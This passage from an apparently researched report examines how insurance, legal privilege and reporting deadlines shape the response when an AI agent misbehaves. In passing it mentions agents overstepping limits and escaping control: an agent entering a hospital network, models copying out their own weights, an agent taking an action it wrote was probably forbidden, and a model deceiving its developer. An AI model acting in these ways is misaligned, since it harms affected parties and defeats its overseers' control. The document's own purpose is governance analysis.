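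All three mainly sell liability cover. Armilla's announcement does not list forensics, shutdown, lost income, retraining or a replacement model. An insurer might pay for an investigation as part of defending a claim, but the investigation would start late and serve the defence.

Armilla also sells its policy alongside cyber and technology cover from the insurer Chaucer, with preset rules for dividing a loss between them. Armilla says Chaucer's part covers breaches, system outages and lost income, while its own covers model behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. Chaucer's part offers $10 million and Armilla's at least $25 million, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. The preset rules should prevent some arguments over who pays first. But if an owner stops its agent because of a worrying sign, without any breach or outage, neither part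 appears to cover its lost income.

A few products come closer to paying for a response. Coalition, a cyber insurer, sells an endorsement for deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people). It covers forensic analysis, legal help with removing the material and crisis communications, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. This helps a company that has been impersonated, but not one whose own AI agent has misbehaved. Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, backs an AI provider's guarantee to its customers about a model's performance. A payment could go towards a replacement model, but it depends on poor performance, and a dangerous model can still perform well.

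There is much less public information about conditions. The ISO forms only remove cover, so any panel, notice deadline or waiting period would come from the policy they amend. None of the three appears in Armilla's announcement. Such conditions are still likely, because liability insurers usually want prompt notice and a say in choosing the defence lawyers. A waiting period, the time before payment begins, is normally part of lost-income cover.

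Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the pairings that the public material addressed, 52.7% were claimed as covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded. The 52.7% is an upper limit, because they counted a threat as covered if the seller's marketing named it. They found that Berkley's exclusion applies to 39 of the 55 threats and ISO's to only three, but they expect ISO's wording to apply more widely in practice.

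### The decision to stop

Suppose an agent earns its owner $30,000 a day, and then a monitor shows a warning sign. Each further day the agent runs carries a 2% chance of $5 million in harm. If that harm occurred, the owner would have to pay $1 million in compensation, and the affected parties would bear the other $4 million. These figures are invented.

Running on costs the owner $20,000 a day in expectation (0.02 × $1 million) and society as a whole $100,000 (0.02 × $5 million). Stopping costs $30,000 in lost income. The agent should therefore stop, but the owner does better by keeping it running. Insurance changes the owner's side of the calculation:

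| Cover | Owner's daily cost of stopping | Owner's expected daily cost of running | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $20,000 | Keeps running |
| 80% of lost income | $6,000 | $20,000 | Stops |
| 90% of the owner's liability | $30,000 | $2,000 | Keeps running |
| Both | $6,000 | $2,000 | Keeps running |

In general, the owner stops when *pL*(1 − *b*) > *Y*(1 − *a*). Here *p* is the daily chance of harm, *L* is the owner's liability if harm occurs, and *Y* is its daily income from the agent. Insurance pays a share *a* of lost income and a share *b* of liability. Lost-income cover reduces what stopping costs the owner, while liability cover reduces the expected cost of running the agent. The specialists mainly sell liability cover, and a precautionary stop usually doesn't trigger lost-income cover. A typical buyer today is therefore closest to the third row, in which the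 owner has the least reason to stop.

The formula leaves out the owner's reputation and fear of bankruptcy, both of which favour caution. But bankruptcy also limits an owner's losses, so a company with few assets may worry less about a $5 million disaster than a rich one would.

Starting from both covers, any one of the following changes would reverse the owner's choice:

| Change in terms | Owner's daily cost of stopping | Owner's expected daily cost of running |
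|---|---|---|
| Liability cover pays 60% instead of 90% | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| The owner pays the first $250,000 of a claim and 10% of the rest | $6,000 | $6,500 |
| The policy caps AI claims at $500,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Liability cover excludes harm after an agreed warning sign | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Lost-income cover pays 95% instead of 80% | $1,500 | $2,000 |

The low cap that buyers complain about would make this owner more careful, but victims would then depend more on the owner's ability to pay. Excluding harm that occurs after a warning has the largest effect, but only if the policy also covers lost income. Without that cover, the owner is back in the first row of the earlier table and keeps the system running.

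Such an exclusion also needs a precise definition of a warning. OpenAI's staff saw an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and decided to let the test continue. If the clause were vague, an insurer could later call that alert a warning, and the owner could call it routine. Worse, an owner that loses cover whenever it records a warning has a reason to monitor less. The policy could require monitoring and set numerical thresholds in advance, like those that let a responder shut down an agent under a retainer.

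A waiting period can undo the benefit of lost-income cover. With that cover alone, a 12-hour wait raises the cost of a one-day stop from $6,000 to $18,000, which is still less than the $20,000 cost of running. A wait longer than 14 hours makes the one-day stop cost more than running. The wait matters less in a longer stop. Over five days, stopping with a 24-hour wait costs $54,000, against nearly $100,000 for running. But an owner that hopes to resolve the problem within a day will think about the one-day figure.

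Insurers have a reason not to offer generous cover for stopping. If one insurer covered both running and stopping the agent, it would expect to pay $18,000 for each day the agent ran (90% of $20,000) and $24,000 for each day it stood idle (80% of $30,000), so it would prefer the agent to keep running. It would also worry that when business was slow, owners might use a warning sign as a pretext to stop the agent and claim on the insurance.

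The owner and insurer together bear $20,000 if the agent runs and $30,000 if it stops, so they have no shared financial reason to stop it. Outsiders bear the other $80,000 of the cost of running. If the owner had to pay for all the harm, running would cost the owner and insurer together $100,000 a day, and both would gain from terms that stopped the agent. With the original two covers, the owner's cost of running would rise to $10,000, more than the $6,000 cost of stopping.

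### Insurers as private regulators

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that insurers can improve safety. An insurer that has sold a policy gains from every loss it prevents, so it has reason to inspect customers, charge careless ones more and require basic precautions. Even crude prices might help, because a premium that rises with the scale of deployment makes a company pay now for harm that might come later. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) adds that insurers' assessments could discourage companies from playing down AI risks.

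Trout accepts that insurance can make people careless, but argues that it does the most good where people already had too little reason to take care. For example, a fireproof house also protects the neighbours, but its owner gets no reward for that. A company that insures the whole street does benefit, so it will press for brick walls. By the same reasoning, an insurer that covered both an AI agent's owner and the businesses the agent might harm would want the agent stopped, but one that covered only the owner would ignore most of the damage.

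Trout did this research before he joined AIUC, and AIUC did not fund it. AIUC's founders include a former Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, and one of Anthropic's co-founders has invested in the company. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI also helped write Trout and colleagues' report, and AI developers would benefit if insurance reassured their customers. Many of the argument's advocates therefore stand to gain if companies buy more AI insurance, though this does not make the argument wrong.

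Sceptics such as Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics whom Trout quotes, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. Cyber insurance gives this view some support, because for years insurers learned about a customer's security mainly from an annual questionnaire. Trout replies that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some required controls, such as a second login check. This is progress, but it came late, and the controls may not carry over to AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP provides underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. She has a commercial reason to say so, but the claim fits cases like PocketOS, where a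 second login check would not have stopped an agent that already held a working token.

Insurers also lack data on losses. Leung and colleagues found that none of the dedicated AI products had published a record of how its claims developed. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. A companion study compared the products with 3,054 public AI incidents and found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change, although the incident records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Drift may attract less publicity than fraud, so the mismatch does not prove that insurers chose badly.

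Trout considers the shortage of data a weak objection, because every new risk begins without a loss history and AI systems are cheap to test. He points out that nuclear insurers, with very little data, estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000. Tests can show how often an agent issues a wrong refund, but they show much less about the size of a rare disaster, and a new model version can make the results out of date. Trout regards the speed of change as the more serious problem.

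His most persuasive example is workplace injury law. After US states made employers clearly liable in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Other changes in factories probably explain part of the fall. Still, the stopping calculation also implies that liability matters, because an insurer has little reason to prevent harm that its customer will never have to pay for.

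### One faulty model, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $40,000 loss from an AI agent. It expects 100 claims a year, or $4 million. If the losses are independent, it will receive about 80 to 120 claims in 19 years out of 20, so it can charge $5 million a year and usually make a profit. Now suppose all the customers use the same model and a single fault causes all the losses. The expected cost is still $4 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of losing $400 million at once, which is 80 years of premiums.

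Real portfolios fall between these extremes, but many companies rely on the same few developers. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* lists dependence on shared suppliers as one way AI makes losses more severe and more correlated. Correlated claims can also arise inside a single company. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims.

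Some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These exclusions protect the insurer's solvency but remove cover when responders are hardest to hire. Leung and colleagues expect more such exclusions and special limits, and found no product that covers these losses across many insurers' customers.

In a severe scenario that Trout and colleagues describe but do not forecast, direct losses reach about $100 billion. To cover losses on that scale, Trout proposes a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI developers would own together. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, since all would pay for one member's disaster. This would give the mutual more influence over safety than a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company and cannot easily refuse what that company wants. But the members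 would also be competitors and might hesitate to show their most valuable models to each other's inspectors.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the industry. Investors receive interest but lose their capital if a defined disaster occurs. For a hurricane, the bond can specify wind speed and location. Leung and colleagues point out that AI has no agreed equivalent, since a provider's outage may cause little loss, while a model that keeps running with a subtle fault may cause a great deal. They expect a government guarantee to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to decide whether to offer one. Any guarantee would have to leave developers with a substantial share of the loss, or it would weaken their reasons to stop a dangerous system in the same way as the 90% liability cover.

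## Legal privilege and what investigators write down

A responder's findings can determine whether an insurer pays, and they can help an opponent win a lawsuit. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Suppose a developer's agent escapes into a hospital's network, and the developer's responder writes that managers had ignored three warnings. If the hospital sues, its lawyers may read that sentence. Companies therefore try to bring their investigations under attorney-client privilege or work-product protection, which affects what investigators write and who may read it.

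### The two protections

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. It can extend to an expert whom the lawyer needs in order to give that advice. The leading case, from 1961, involved an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's complicated tax affairs, and lawyers now apply the same reasoning to forensic firms. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect litigation.

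*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes the limits of attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Neither protects facts, so a company cannot hide the date of a break-in by telling its lawyer, although it may be able to withhold the lawyer's analysis. An opponent can overcome work-product protection by showing that it substantially needs the material and has no reasonable way to get an equivalent. Showing a privileged document to almost any outsider can end the privilege, whereas work-product protection usually survives unless an adversary obtains the document.

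These rules explain why a breach attorney so often hires the responder. A forensic firm that works for the client's IT department provides an ordinary business service. If the firm works for the lawyer instead, the client can argue that the firm's findings are part of legal advice. The client, the outside law firm and the forensic firm usually sign a contract together. CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

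### What courts look at

A company needs to know how an intruder got in whether or not anybody sues, so nearly every investigation has a business purpose as well as a legal one. Courts use different tests to decide which purpose drove the work. Some ask whether litigation was the "driving force" behind a document, while others give less weight to the main motive. Many also ask whether the company would have produced much the same document if it hadn't expected a lawsuit.

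The evidence mostly concerns who hired, supervised and paid the firm, what its contract said, what it wrote and who received the result. The table shows the role these facts played in four cases, based on accounts by Schwarcz and colleagues and in Greenwald's *Cyber Breach Response*.

| Case | In favour of protection | Against protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One (2020) | Outside lawyers directed the forensic firm and received its report first | The firm already had a contract for nearly identical services; about 50 employees, four regulators and an auditor received the report | Disclosure |
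| Clark Hill (2021) | Outside lawyers brought in a new security firm | The report gave security advice; IT staff and the FBI received it | Disclosure |
| Rutter's (2021) | Outside lawyers were involved in hiring the firm | The client paid the firm and received the report directly; its IT staff worked alongside the investigators | Disclosure |
| Experian (2017) | Outside lawyers hired the firm and used its report to plan the defence | The firm had worked for Experian before | Protection |

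Capital One, a bank, lost the personal data of 100 million customers in 2019. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after it discovered the theft, and together they engaged Mandiant, which had worked for the bank since 2015. This arrangement was standard practice, but the court ruled against the bank, concluding that Mandiant would have written much the same report without any litigation. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) quotes a similar ruling against the health insurer Premera. After Premera's lawyers took over, Mandiant did the same work as before but reported to them and labelled its messages "privileged".

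This reasoning makes a retainer riskier, because the earlier contract suggests the firm is doing routine work. The Capital One court advised companies to use different firms, different contracts or different teams if they wanted protection. A client that follows this advice may lose some of the speed it paid for.

Clark Hill, itself a law firm, said it had run a separate investigation for its lawyers. The court found that the firm had "papered the arrangement" to prevent disclosure, according to Clifford Chance's *New federal district court decision continues trend* (2021). Under the contract in Rutter's, the forensic firm was to find out whether a breach had happened. The court took this as a sign that the company did not yet expect a lawsuit. Many AI investigations would start with a similar question, because the client first wants to know whether its agent did anything wrong.

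Experian faced its first lawsuit the day after it announced its breach, and more than forty others followed. It withheld the full report from its own incident response team, which helped it in court but cannot have helped the people repairing its systems. Courts do not always require such tight restrictions. In 2021 a judge protected an IBM report for the hotel company Marriott from disclosure, even though it contained security recommendations.

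### How often protection fails

Greenwald, a litigator at the law firm Jenner & Block, counted twelve disputes over breach consultants' work between 2015 and 2025. Courts ordered disclosure in nine and upheld protection in three, which he names as Target, Experian and Solara Medical Supplies. The count seems to leave out Marriott, which would bring the total to nine disclosures in thirteen disputes.

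Both figures cover only disputes that reached a ruling. Opponents seldom fight over a report they don't know about, and many companies settle first, so a typical report is much less likely to end up in court than the count suggests. A ruling can also protect only part of a consultant's work. In a 2024 case against Samsung, a judge protected a memo the consultant wrote only for the lawyers, but did not accept that the rest of the work was privileged.

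The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied privilege more broadly in October 2025. FirstEnergy, an electricity company, had run two internal investigations after prosecutors linked it to a bribery scheme. A trial court ordered it to give shareholders all the related documents, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that order, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (2025) recounts. According to Debevoise's *Sixth Circuit Finds Privilege Applicable to Internal Investigation* (2025), privilege depended on whether the company had sought legal advice, not on whether it later used that advice to make business decisions.

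Defence lawyers hope to use this ruling in breach cases. The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) argues that the ruling gives companies a good answer to the claim that forensic reports are business records. But the article, by lawyers who defend companies, accepts that a company weakens its case if its security team starts the investigation before calling a lawyer. FirstEnergy did not concern a breach, and trial courts outside the Sixth Circuit do not have to follow it.

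### Two investigations at once

Greenwald suggests running two investigations, as Target did after its 2013 breach, using two teams from one consulting firm. One team helped Target repair its systems, and its work was open to discovery. The other worked only for the lawyers and did not communicate with the response team, and the court protected its work. Greenwald concedes that in a crisis this may seem "inconceivable and counterintuitive" to executives, who have to pay twice and keep one set of experts away from the repair. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* also recommends two tracks and warns that they must operate independently in practice.

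None of the practising breach lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed endorsed dual investigations as a way to improve confidentiality, and they generally considered them too expensive and unnecessary. One said that people had misread the Target case, in which the company needed two investigations because the payment card industry's rules already required an independent one, not because two would improve confidentiality.

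Dual investigations would be even harder for an AI incident, because few people can analyse a model's behaviour and the developer would have to give two teams access to its logs and models. The teams might also reach different estimates of how often the agent failed, and the plaintiff would see only one.

### What lawyers tell investigators to write

A simpler way to keep findings from an opponent is not to write a report. The best evidence on this practice comes from 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 insurance professionals and 5 others. Papers by Woods and colleagues and by Schwarcz and colleagues both draw on these interviews, so neither independently confirms the other. The second stage of the research included 23 of the lawyers and focused on how they direct investigations.

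All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer recalled receiving written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. A forensic investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to list the client's mistakes.

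Lawyers were particularly wary of written recommendations. If an investigator proposes nine repairs and the client makes three, a future plaintiff can ask about the other six. Many lawyers preferred to give this advice orally or in slides. Forensic investigators replied that clients cannot copy thousands of network addresses from a phone call, and that the employee who heard the advice may leave before anyone acts on it. IT managers also use written recommendations to argue for a bigger budget.

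When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it closely. One lawyer told investigators to avoid adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator described spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a server was vulnerable. It may be fair to remove a phrase like "pervasive culture of non-compliance", since an investigator hired to trace an intrusion might know little about the company's culture, but removing the server's vulnerability could leave the report without the cause of the intrusion.

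Some lawyers were more willing to request a report when the client's security had been good. The worst failures are therefore the least likely to appear in the written record, which makes companies look better prepared than they are.

Lawyers also restricted who could read or hear the findings. Most limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers, so technical employees might join a call to supply information and then have to leave. Regulators, like insurers, usually received oral answers. One regulator said he asked for a report only half-heartedly, because there usually wasn't one.

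These precautions can slow the response. An investigator may have to send questions to the client through the lawyer, and short-lived evidence can disappear in the meantime. A newly hired firm also has to learn the client's network during the emergency. But some participants thought lawyers caused no delay, and the researchers did not measure how long containment took.

The sample was good in some respects. It included people from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the technical firms that worked with more than two insurers. But the researchers recruited partly through contacts and recommendations, did not record how many people declined, and spoke to no in-house general counsel. For many interviews they have only notes, because recording made participants uncomfortable. Schwarcz and colleagues accept that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is, so a practice reported by half of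 the 23 lawyers cannot be assumed to occur in half of US investigations. Forensic firms complained most about missing reports, but they also earn money by writing them.

### Does confidentiality help people speak frankly?

The lawyers had a reasonable defence. People investigating an emergency make guesses, and many turn out to be wrong. In one case a chief executive believed that the intruder had entered through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the break-in had started earlier. A plaintiff could rely heavily on an email containing the first theory. Lawyers also said that some recommendations were standard lists or sales pitches. Shumaker argues that privilege exists to allow candid analysis, not to hide bad facts.

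This defence would be stronger if lawyers trusted privilege, because investigators could then write frank reports that opponents could not obtain. But many lawyers stopped trusting it after the Capital One case, and they now protect the client by keeping the analysis off paper, which leaves even the client without a full account.

Schwarcz and colleagues argue that the precautions are out of proportion, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit and few lawsuits reach discovery. A rough calculation shows when they may be right. Suppose a case has a 4% chance of reaching discovery, the court then has a 75% chance of ordering disclosure, and the report would add $1.5 million to the settlement. The expected cost of writing it is $45,000 (0.04 × 0.75 × $1.5 million). If written recommendations cut the chance of a second $1 million incident by five percentage points, they save an expected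 $50,000, which is slightly more than that cost and makes the report worth writing.

These figures are invented, except for the 75%, which comes from Greenwald's count. On these assumptions, AI control incidents could create worse incentives than ordinary breaches. If an agent has damaged a hospital, the chance that a case reaches discovery might be 20%, which would raise the expected cost of the report to $225,000. The hospital would also bear much of the cost of a second incident, so the client would gain less than $50,000 from preventing one. A lawyer who advised against a report would then be serving the client well, at the expense of outsiders.

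### A different kind of privilege

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for cyber incident response. A breach would trigger it, whether or not the company hired a lawyer, and it would cover discussions among the company's own technical staff. The company could share its report with insurers, regulators or business partners without losing protection. Earlier proposals would also have covered security work before a breach. The researchers reject that extension because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure discourages such work, and because plaintiffs need those documents to show that a company was careless.

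They also suggest a rule of evidence modelled on one for physical accidents. If a shop repairs a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. A similar rule would let a company fix its security without giving the plaintiff evidence of negligence.

In return, companies would have to disclose more facts. One version would extend existing federal reporting duties to all severe incidents. A more ambitious version would require the automatic collection of server logs, disk images and other evidence for use in later lawsuits. Similarly, the payment card industry already requires a certified investigator to examine certain breaches and share the findings.

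The proposal would work only if lawmakers adopted both parts. Companies would have good reason to lobby for the privilege alone. That privilege would improve their internal reports but make it harder to hold them responsible. The disclosure part should be easier to apply to AI agents than to many older systems, because the software around an agent can record each step as it happens.

### Records that exist before the lawyer arrives

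Software records an AI agent's prompts and tool calls as part of normal operation, so a company can hardly claim it created those records for a lawyer. Courts already treat much of the raw evidence in a breach, such as event logs, as available to plaintiffs. Reruns and root-cause analysis begin later, and a lawyer can commission them. The table is based on the reasoning in breach cases, and courts may decide differently about AI evidence.

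| Material | Likely to be protected? | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tool calls and transcripts | No | What the agent did, what limits it had and what it wrote before acting |
| Monitor alerts and staff messages about them | Usually not | Who knew of a warning, and when |
| The agent's answers to staff after the incident | Not without a lawyer's direction | Apparent admissions, some of them false |
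| Safety tests from before the incident | Rarely | Whether the company already knew of the fault |
| Reruns and model analysis after the incident | Possibly | How often the agent fails and which safeguard would have stopped it |
| Root-cause report with recommendations | Disputed | Who made the mistakes and which repairs the client declined |

A server log normally records only events, but an agent's transcript may also include its written reasoning. An agent might write that an action is probably forbidden and then take it anyway. Lawyers can ask a human investigator to remove careless language from a draft, but they must not alter the transcript. Staff can make matters worse by asking the agent afterward why it acted as it did. An answer like the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked could sound like a confession in court, however unreliable it is. A company would be wise to leave such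 questions to investigators.

Discovery could give an affected party the agent's log when the developer will not share it. This helps hold the developer responsible, but a lawsuit may take years, so the log would arrive too late to help contain the incident.

Developers may also be cautious about sharing an explanation. In a 2023 case over a breach at the American Medical Collection Agency, a court found that giving a short forensic analysis to potential opponents had waived work-product protection for the full report. A developer's lawyer could reasonably cite this ruling to refuse to send the hospital a summary of the investigation. The ruling is a weaker reason to withhold the log, which was probably never protected. The two sides could agree that the developer will send the raw record immediately and keep its analysis separate. The Legal Intelligencer gives similar advice to vendors and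 their customers.

If a lawyer commissions 300 reruns of the incident and the agent fails in 60, the plaintiff may never see that result. In an ordinary breach, the plaintiff's own expert can often study the same logs and reach a conclusion, but the expert can't repeat an AI test if the developer has withdrawn the model or never released it. The plaintiff could then argue a substantial need for the lawyer's results, and this argument may succeed more often than it does in breach cases. If the developer preserved the exact model and settings, a court could order a new test without opening the lawyer's file.

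Companies have a reason to keep fewer logs because the legal protection for them is weak. US law generally requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but not to have recorded everything beforehand. A company that deletes transcripts after a week under an ordinary privacy policy may have little left when someone complains. Keeping fewer logs directly conflicts with the official advice to monitor agents closely and retain the evidence.

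Publicizing an outside investigation may also weaken a claim of privilege. In a case against the insurer Dominion Dental, the court counted it against the company that it had told customers about hiring a leading security firm. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said publicly that its outside advisers would validate its findings and suggest improvements. Such statements are useful to the public, but they resemble the business purposes that have defeated privilege. A company that wants credit for an outside investigation may therefore face requests for the report from its opponents in court.

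### Prompts as evidence

The AI tools that responders use to sort evidence create more records. An investigator might paste a thousand log entries into a model and ask it to list every security mistake. The prompt and the answer would then exist in writing, even if the lawyer had told the investigator not to produce a report.

Wallace and Burnett's *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem* describes US law on such records as unsettled in mid-2026. Some courts have ordered parties to hand over prompts, outputs, account details and testing records relevant to a claim. Others have protected lawyers' prompts or AI-assisted preparation for a lawsuit. Courts have also disagreed recently about whether a user who puts material into an outside company's AI tool loses the protection by, in a sense, sharing it with that company.

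Wallace and Burnett name none of these cases, and Burnett runs RadarFirst, which sells incident management software. A lawyer can therefore start from their summary but still needs to read the rulings. The summary does fit the older doctrine, in which a document's purpose and recipients both matter. Wallace and Burnett advise investigators to use company-controlled AI tools under a lawyer's direction and to limit how long those tools keep data. They also want companies to preserve the incident's own prompts, outputs and logs. Investigators need to keep these records separate from their analysis, because a deletion rule meant for the analysis could destroy the evidence.

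### Outside the United States

Much of this behaviour depends on American discovery rules. In Germany, for example, a civil claimant has no general right to search an opponent's files before trial and normally has to identify the particular document it wants. A German company therefore has less reason to fear that a frank internal report will reach a plaintiff. Woods and colleagues heard anecdotally that lawyers outside the US were involved in incident response but less central to it. This supports the explanation only weakly, because nearly all their evidence is American.

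In Europe, a regulator or prosecutor may still demand records, and a company may want to keep a damaging report from its insurer or customers. Legal protection can also be narrower. Shumaker warns that some countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, and advises multinational companies to use outside lawyers instead. A German developer with American customers may also face a US lawsuit, so its lawyers might follow the American habit of avoiding written reports during an investigation in Munich.

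## Duties to report and the incentive to delay

Some laws require companies to report an incident within days. A notification clock is this time limit together with the event that starts it. The clock usually starts when the company learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened. Hiring a responder can start the clock, because the responder's job is to find out what happened.

### The parts of a clock

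For each reporting deadline, a company needs to know who must report, to whom, what event starts the reporting period and how long that period lasts. The table compares eight sets of rules, four on cybersecurity or personal data and four on AI.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stock markets. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) covers sectors such as energy and health care. NIS2 is a broadly similar EU directive. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws for developers of the most powerful models. "Provider" is the AI Act's term for a company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name.

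| Rules | Who tells whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | The business that owns the data tells the people affected and often the state attorney general | Usually, discovering that an unauthorised person acquired certain personal data | 30 to 60 days where a state sets a number; otherwise "without unreasonable delay" or similar | Yes, in all 50 states |
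| SEC rule | A listed company tells investors | Deciding that a cyber incident is material | 4 business days | Yes |
| CIRCIA | An operator in a critical sector tells CISA | Reasonably believing that a serious cyber incident has occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | No |
| NIS2 | A company in one of 18 sectors tells a national authority | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for the final report | Yes, through national laws |
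| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system tells a national authority | Establishing a likely link between the system and a serious incident; the outer limit runs from awareness | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not in practice |
| EU code of practice | A developer that signed tells the EU's AI Office | Becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Yes, for those that signed |
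| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer tells the state's emergency services office | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | A frontier developer tells a new office in the state's financial regulator | Accounts differ | 72 hours | No; from January 1, 2027 |

CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its main duties depend on a rule that CISA has not yet put into force. The final version went to the White House on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The final text is not public, so companies do not know how far CISA changed the triggers that businesses objected to (the law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public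 Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

The SEC's four-day deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, though the company must decide whether it is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the rule. According to LexBlog's summary, they complained, among other things, that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the authorities. Five trade associations asked the SEC again in April 2026 to withdraw or narrow the rule, freewritings.law reports.

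In Europe, the 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different part of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, but it applies only to high-risk systems. A provider therefore probably has nothing to report under it until those dates.

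The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which include reporting for the largest ones, according to National Law Review. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers of the largest models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" whether or not they signed it. The code also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out, which is the closest any of these rules comes to naming a control incident. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and that the office will receive serious-incident reports as well.

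New York's 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's 15 days, as Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The event that starts the period matters as much as its length. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also let the period start when the developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. A developer that took two weeks to decide would meet the first deadline but miss the second, so developers need to check the amended text before January.

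The report can be brief. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could supply all of that before a responder had found the cause.

### One incident, several clocks

Suppose a payroll company uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' employee records. One night the agent changes the bank details of 2,000 workers at a chain of warehouses. It also copies 600 names and Social Security numbers into a folder that the payroll company's other customers can open. Nobody suffers physical harm. The payroll company is the deployer, and the warehouse chain owns the data.

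In the US, the payroll company has to tell the warehouse chain promptly, because state breach laws generally require a vendor to alert the owner of the data. Their contract may also set a specific deadline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *Cyber Incident Response* that many contracts between businesses require notice within 24 to 72 hours. The chain then has to notify the 600 workers if an unauthorised person acquired their numbers or, in some states, only had access to them. A responder would start with the folder's access log.

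The 2,000 changed bank details probably don't trigger a reporting deadline under state breach laws, which mainly cover people obtaining data, not altering it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader and counts accidental alteration or loss as a breach. A European warehouse chain would have 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. That exception would be hard to claim if wages had been paid into the wrong accounts.

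The SEC's rule applies only if one of the companies is publicly traded and the incident is material to its investors. The SEC says accidental events can count, so a company may have to report an incident even if there was no attacker. But 600 exposed numbers would rarely be material to a large company's investors. NIS2 applies only in the sectors it lists, and only if the disruption, loss or damage is serious.

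SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the duty to report on the model's developer, and neither would apply here. Morrison Foerster notes that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, which in California means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's law also covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer, but the payroll agent didn't injure anyone or deceive its developer.

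Small differences in the facts change who must be told. The next table assumes two unlisted companies outside the sectors that NIS2 and CIRCIA cover.

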